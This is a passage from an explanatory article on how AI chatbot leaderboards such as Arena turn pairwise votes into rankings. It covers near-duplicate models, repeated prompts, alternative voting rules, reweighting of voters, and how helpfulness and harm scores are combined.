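| Two sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 | 43% |
| Same developer, different generations | 1.12 | 1.06 | – |
| Unrelated | 1 | 1 | 35% |

Decisiveness multiplies the gap in strength, so a value of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. Results between near-copies are probably more decisive because the models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, which leaves voters to judge the few details that differ. Between unrelated models, differences in taste pull the result closer to even. The effect is much weaker when ties count as half wins, as they do on Arena. A smaller set of votes from 2025 also showed more decisive results between related models, but with wide margins of error.

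This matters most to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the new one's win rate over the old to within 3 percentage points. When the estimate relied on votes against other opponents, an error of 2.5 points remained however many votes the developer collected.

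Removing a model can also reorder the rest. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from their Arena data, 28 others moved, one by ten places, and there were five changes to the top ten. However, only about 1.5% of all pairs swapped order, and some of those swaps would have happened just from losing votes, since the removal discarded 6.2% of them. The same thing can happen when Arena retires old models, if it also drops their votes.

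### Repeated prompts

Popular kinds of prompts affect the ranking just as near-copies of models do. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models on 500 difficult Arena prompts, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. When they added 250 copies of prompts on which the top model did badly, that model fell well down the Elo ranking.

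Their alternative treats the ranking as a game with three players. One picks a prompt and scores when it separates two models. The other two pick rival models and try to win. The players settle into an equilibrium, where none of them would gain by changing only their own choice, and each model is rated on how well it would do against those choices. Copies of a prompt share the weight of one prompt, so the top model stayed first even with 500 copies. That model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was also the judge and may have favoured its own answers, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two ways of rating.

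A ranking should ignore repeated prompts when someone floods the site with them, because the copies add no information. But if a million people need help with spreadsheets, the repetition shows what people want, and a rating that counts their prompts only once no longer measures the average user's preference. Arena compromises by capping the most frequent prompts.

Equilibrium ratings would also be hard to use on Arena. They need a result for every pair of models on every prompt, but Arena shows each prompt to only two models. They can handle tens of models, and Arena lists more than 400. The ratings depend largely on a small number of prompts that separate the best models, so anyone trying to game the rankings could target those prompts.

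### Other ways to count the votes

A site that wants A to win the opening example could look for the order that overrules the fewest votes. With 100 voters and three pairs there are 300 votes. The order A, B, C overrules 98 of them, and B, A, C overrules 100. Finding the best order by trying them all is impractical for hundreds of models, so Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, look for ratings that minimise a smooth version of this count:

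$$\sum_{a,b}N(a,b)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{(\theta_a-\theta_b)/\tau}}$$

where $N(a,b)$ is the number of votes for $a$ over $b$, and $\tau$ sets how closely the curve follows a plain count. Each overruled vote adds at most 1, however far apart the ratings are. In Bradley–Terry the penalty keeps growing with the gap, which is why B's perfect record against C had so much influence.

Lanctot and colleagues proved that if one model beats every rival head to head, the best solution ranks it first. The usual search method doesn't always find that solution. Across election and sports data, it put such a winner first in 92% to 100% of cases with up to 500 candidates, but in only 56% of cases with more. On records of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, the method misordered about 8.1 of the 21 pairs of players in each game, compared with 8.3 for Elo. Lanctot and colleagues did not test it on Arena votes.

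*Differential Voting* (2026) reports that in simulations with mixed groups of voters, Bradley–Terry often failed to rank the head-to-head winner first, while a similar smooth rule always did. But the smooth rule's ratings give only an order, so a lead in rating would no longer indicate a model's chance of winning.

A tiny change in who votes can also change the majority winner. If the second group made up 51% of voters instead of 49%, B would beat A head to head and the new rule would put B first. Bradley–Terry would put B first in both cases, which is an advantage for a site with an uncertain sample of voters.

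All these methods start from head-to-head totals, which can hide whether a minority is badly served. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them from f to a. A second population has mixed preferences but the same head-to-head results. Bradley–Terry therefore gives both populations the same ranking, with a, b and c on top. Everyone in the second population has their favourite among those three, but for 40% of the first, those are the three models they like least.

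The group proposes building the list so that, for any model outside the top $k$, not much more than $1/k$ of users prefer it to every model on the list. For a top three, the limit is about a third, so the list would include f or another model that the 40% liked. In a simulation based on 20 categories of Arena prompts, the Bradley–Terry ranking broke the strict version of this rule for the top four and top five models when users within a category had similar tastes, but met it when their tastes varied widely.

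The method needs several comparisons from each user, chosen based on their earlier answers, but the average voter in Arena's older data cast only a few votes. It would be simpler to publish separate rankings for large groups of users with different needs, as Arena already does for some kinds of prompts.

### Whose judgements count

These rules all describe the people who voted, and the early voters were probably mostly hobbyists and researchers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* calls Arena's voters a large and changing public, so votes from different years may also reflect different standards. A vote doesn't include the voter's age, country or occupation, so outsiders know much more about the prompts than about the people who wrote them.

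Pollsters correct an unbalanced sample by reweighting it. Each person's answer gets the weight

$$w_g=\frac{\text{group } g\text{'s share of the population}}{\text{group } g\text{'s share of the sample}}$$

If people over 55 cast 5% of the votes but make up 30% of the population, weighting votes to match the population would count each of their votes six times and everyone else's about 0.74 times. If the groups disagree, this moves the average towards the public's view. Age would be a sensible characteristic to weight by first, since it divided HUMAINE's participants most.

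Reweighting reduces precision. In this example, the margin of error grows by about half, as if the site had lost 57% of its votes. Reweighting also makes rigging easier, because a false vote from an account that claims to be over 55 would count eight times as much as one from a younger account. A site would need to verify ages or limit the weights.

Reweighting the votes leaves some gaps. A 60-year-old who compares chatbots for fun may have little in common with one who uses a chatbot only to write to the council, and if nobody in a group votes, there is nothing to reweight. Reweighting also doesn't change what voters ask or whether they notice errors. The site must also choose which population to represent, and adults worldwide, current chatbot users and companies buying a model would each give a different result. Recruiting a balanced panel, as HUMAINE and PRISM did, solves more of these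 problems but yields far fewer votes.

### Adding up different qualities

A site that measures several dimensions and adds up the scores has similar problems. For example, three invented models could be scored on usefulness and safety, weighted equally, where safety is the percentage of answers that are not harmful.

| Model | Usefulness (out of 100) | Harmful answers | Equal-weight total | Within a 0.5% limit |
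|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 2.0% | 94.0 | No |
| Y | 84 | 0.4% | 91.8 | Yes |
| Z | 80 | 0.1% | 90.0 | Yes |

X comes first although it gives 20,000 harmful answers per million, compared with 1,000 for Z. The weights are equal, but safety has little influence because the three safety scores differ by less than 2 points. Safety would need 79% of the weight before Y overtook X. A site that publishes its weights without the spread of each score can therefore mislead readers about how much each score affects the ranking.

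Weights suit qualities that people would trade for each other, such as speed and thoroughness. Arena's optional factuality adjustment works this way. For harm, a limit makes more sense, because better recipes for most users don't make up for the harm to someone defrauded with the model's help. A 0.5% limit would exclude X and put Y first.

With a threshold, a model just inside the limit passes and one just outside fails, even if the difference between them is due to chance. Distinguishing a true rate of 0.4% from a limit of 0.5% takes about 15,000 test answers. Making a passing model safer also doesn't improve its result.

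Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what happens when these judgements are mixed without labels. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each kind of judgement separately and on both together, and counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts.

| Training data and method | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
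|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness votes only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness votes only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, judged by the low end of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the last row, the reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer and uses a value near the bottom. An answer then needs to do reasonably well by both standards, which resembles a threshold. This nearly halved the preference for harmful answers but lowered helpfulness by two percentage points. Keeping the labels would still be better, because a developer could then apply a separate limit to harm.

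Reporting each dimension separately removes the need to choose weights. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that benchmarks should disclose how they combine results and name the dimensions that nobody should rank. In *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of eight computer science researchers, participants preferred arena rankings to fixed benchmarks but wanted breakdowns by subject instead of one composite score. Seven of the eight also asked for cost information.

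However, separate scores make selective advertising easier. If ten equally good models compete in eight unrelated rankings, each model has a 57% chance of leading at least one by luck, and its developer can advertise only that ranking.

### How well a single score works

Defenders of the single score can point out that Arena's real votes look very little like the example of A, B and C. Bakshi and colleagues compared models' direct results with the results implied by their shared opponents. For pairs of unrelated models, which received about 89% of votes, the slope between the two was 0.99. A slope of 1 would mean that the indirect results didn't tend to overstate or understate the gap in the direct ones.

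Correcting for near-copies also left the order almost unchanged. Models moved by an average of 2.2 points, and none moved by more than 8 points or three places. In the 2025 data, a different correction moved some models by up to 21 points, mostly those whose answers were least like other models'. A shift that large could reorder the top five on the November 2026 list. The leaderboard's broad order is therefore a reliable summary of voters' preferences, but the order of models with similar scores depends partly on the method.

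A slope near 1 is an average over many pairs, and individual pairs can still differ from it. Frick and colleagues predicted votes much better when they took the prompt into account, so a single score is a good guide to the average battle but a poorer guide to a particular user's needs. The slope also doesn't measure whether the voters resemble the public or whether the answers they preferred were accurate and safe.

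The single score is also easy to check. Anyone with the votes can run Arena's published code and should get the same numbers, and Arena has no weights between dimensions to adjust in a customer's favour. A site that adds dimensions could keep most of this advantage by fixing its weights and thresholds before collecting votes, and by publishing the separate scores next to the total.
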